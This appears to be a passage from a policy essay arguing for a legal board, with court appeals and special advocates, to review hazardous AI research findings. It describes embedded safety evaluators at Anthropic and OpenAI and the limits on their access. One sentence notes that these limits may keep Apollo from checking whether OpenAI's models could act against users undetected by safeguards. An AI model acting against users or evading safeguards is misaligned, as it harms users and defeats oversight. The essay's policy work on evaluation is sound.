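### A court and an advocate for release

A board with legal power could still be wrong, so its decisions should be open to appeal. One template is a draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block an AI model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates thought this was too weak.

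The bill concerns models, but the same procedure could apply to findings. It would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas an inventor under a patent secrecy order has to persuade the agency that requested the order. A court would also be independent of the agencies that might use the finding. However, the word "imminent" would cover a working attack on bank encryption, but probably not a discovery that would help someone build a weapon in five years.

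A court also takes time, and anyone can post a finding online in seconds, so the board would need the power to impose a short hold while the government prepared its case. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar restraint in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, if it was brief and the censor had to go to court promptly and prove its case there.

The judge would also need to hear from both sides. A company that made a hazardous finding may be glad to keep it secret, and the patients who would benefit from its release don't know it exists. An independent advocate with a security clearance could read the finding, argue for its release and appeal if the board refused. British courts use special advocates in a similar way when the government relies on secret evidence against someone.

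Advocates who have seen secret evidence generally cannot discuss the case freely with the person they represent. An advocate for releasing a finding would have the same difficulty, because she could not ask patients' groups about a cure without revealing it. She could consult doctors with security clearance instead. Her pay and reappointment should not depend on the board or on any company whose findings it reviews.

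### Outsiders inside AI companies

In 2026 the AI companies began to let some outsiders examine secret information to assess the safety of models, but these outsiders do not decide which findings to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information.

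METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

The earlier arrangement had looked more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet the company removed nothing. They had seen only an internal report, whereas the later team had much deeper access, which gives a company reason to remove more.

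OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published the terms of their projects in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further conditions from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

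| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | None announced | Cannot use what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
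| What the assessor may disclose | Whether its findings depend on removed evidence | How removals and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether removals affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and removals. A board for AI findings could similarly send an unedited record of each decision to a legislative committee or a court.

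Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. When the company chooses what outsiders may see, they can only describe the gaps in their assessments.

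These arrangements do show that outsiders can handle secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A board would need similar rules, although each restriction leaves fewer colleagues who could notice a bad decision.

### Would companies and rivals bypass the board?

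Critics can object that somebody else will publish the finding anyway. A researcher in another country matched Google's circuits within two months, which supports this objection. Partnership on AI adds that a competitor may take advantage of a responsible company's delay to launch its own version. The board can answer the objection only partly. It should estimate how long others will need, and withhold a finding only if defenders can do something useful in that time. Two months may be enough to patch a browser, but not to replace the encryption in every bank. When a rival is close to the same finding, the board can warn the people at risk and stop withholding it.

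Companies might also not submit their findings. A legal duty to report would help, but officials cannot enforce it if they don't know a finding exists. Ezell and Bucknall list changes to liability rules among their remedies for companies that conceal risks. A legislature could, for example, make a company pay more for any harm caused by a finding it should have reported.

### Would the board be too slow?

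A board that spent one working day on each finding could review about 220 a year. At that rate, it would need 28 years to review the serious software flaws that Project Glasswing reported, so most findings cannot go to the full board.

Partnership on AI suggests identifying low-risk work quickly so that researchers can publish it without waiting. Ordinary software flaws could go straight to the software's maker under existing disclosure rules. A small staff could sort the other findings and send the board only those that could cause severe harm and would be hard to defend against, starting with the most urgent medical findings. Board members could check a random sample of the findings the staff had cleared. Even this process might burden small companies, which cannot afford a large review department, so the board would have to do more of the work for them.

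### Would companies capture the board?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

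Gyges wrote before the October agreement. METR has since criticized Anthropic's safety claims and disclosed how much evidence the company removed, so friendly evaluators can evidently report unwelcome facts. METR had found less to criticize earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The objection about authority still stands, because METR has access to Anthropic at the company's invitation.

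A board created by law would not depend on an invitation. The law could guarantee its budget, give members a single fixed term and bar them from working for an AI company for several years afterwards. The ban would deter some of the best candidates, who could earn far more in the industry, so the salary would have to be high. The ban would also not address members who sincerely share the outlook of the industry or the security agencies, which is another reason to draw some members by lot.
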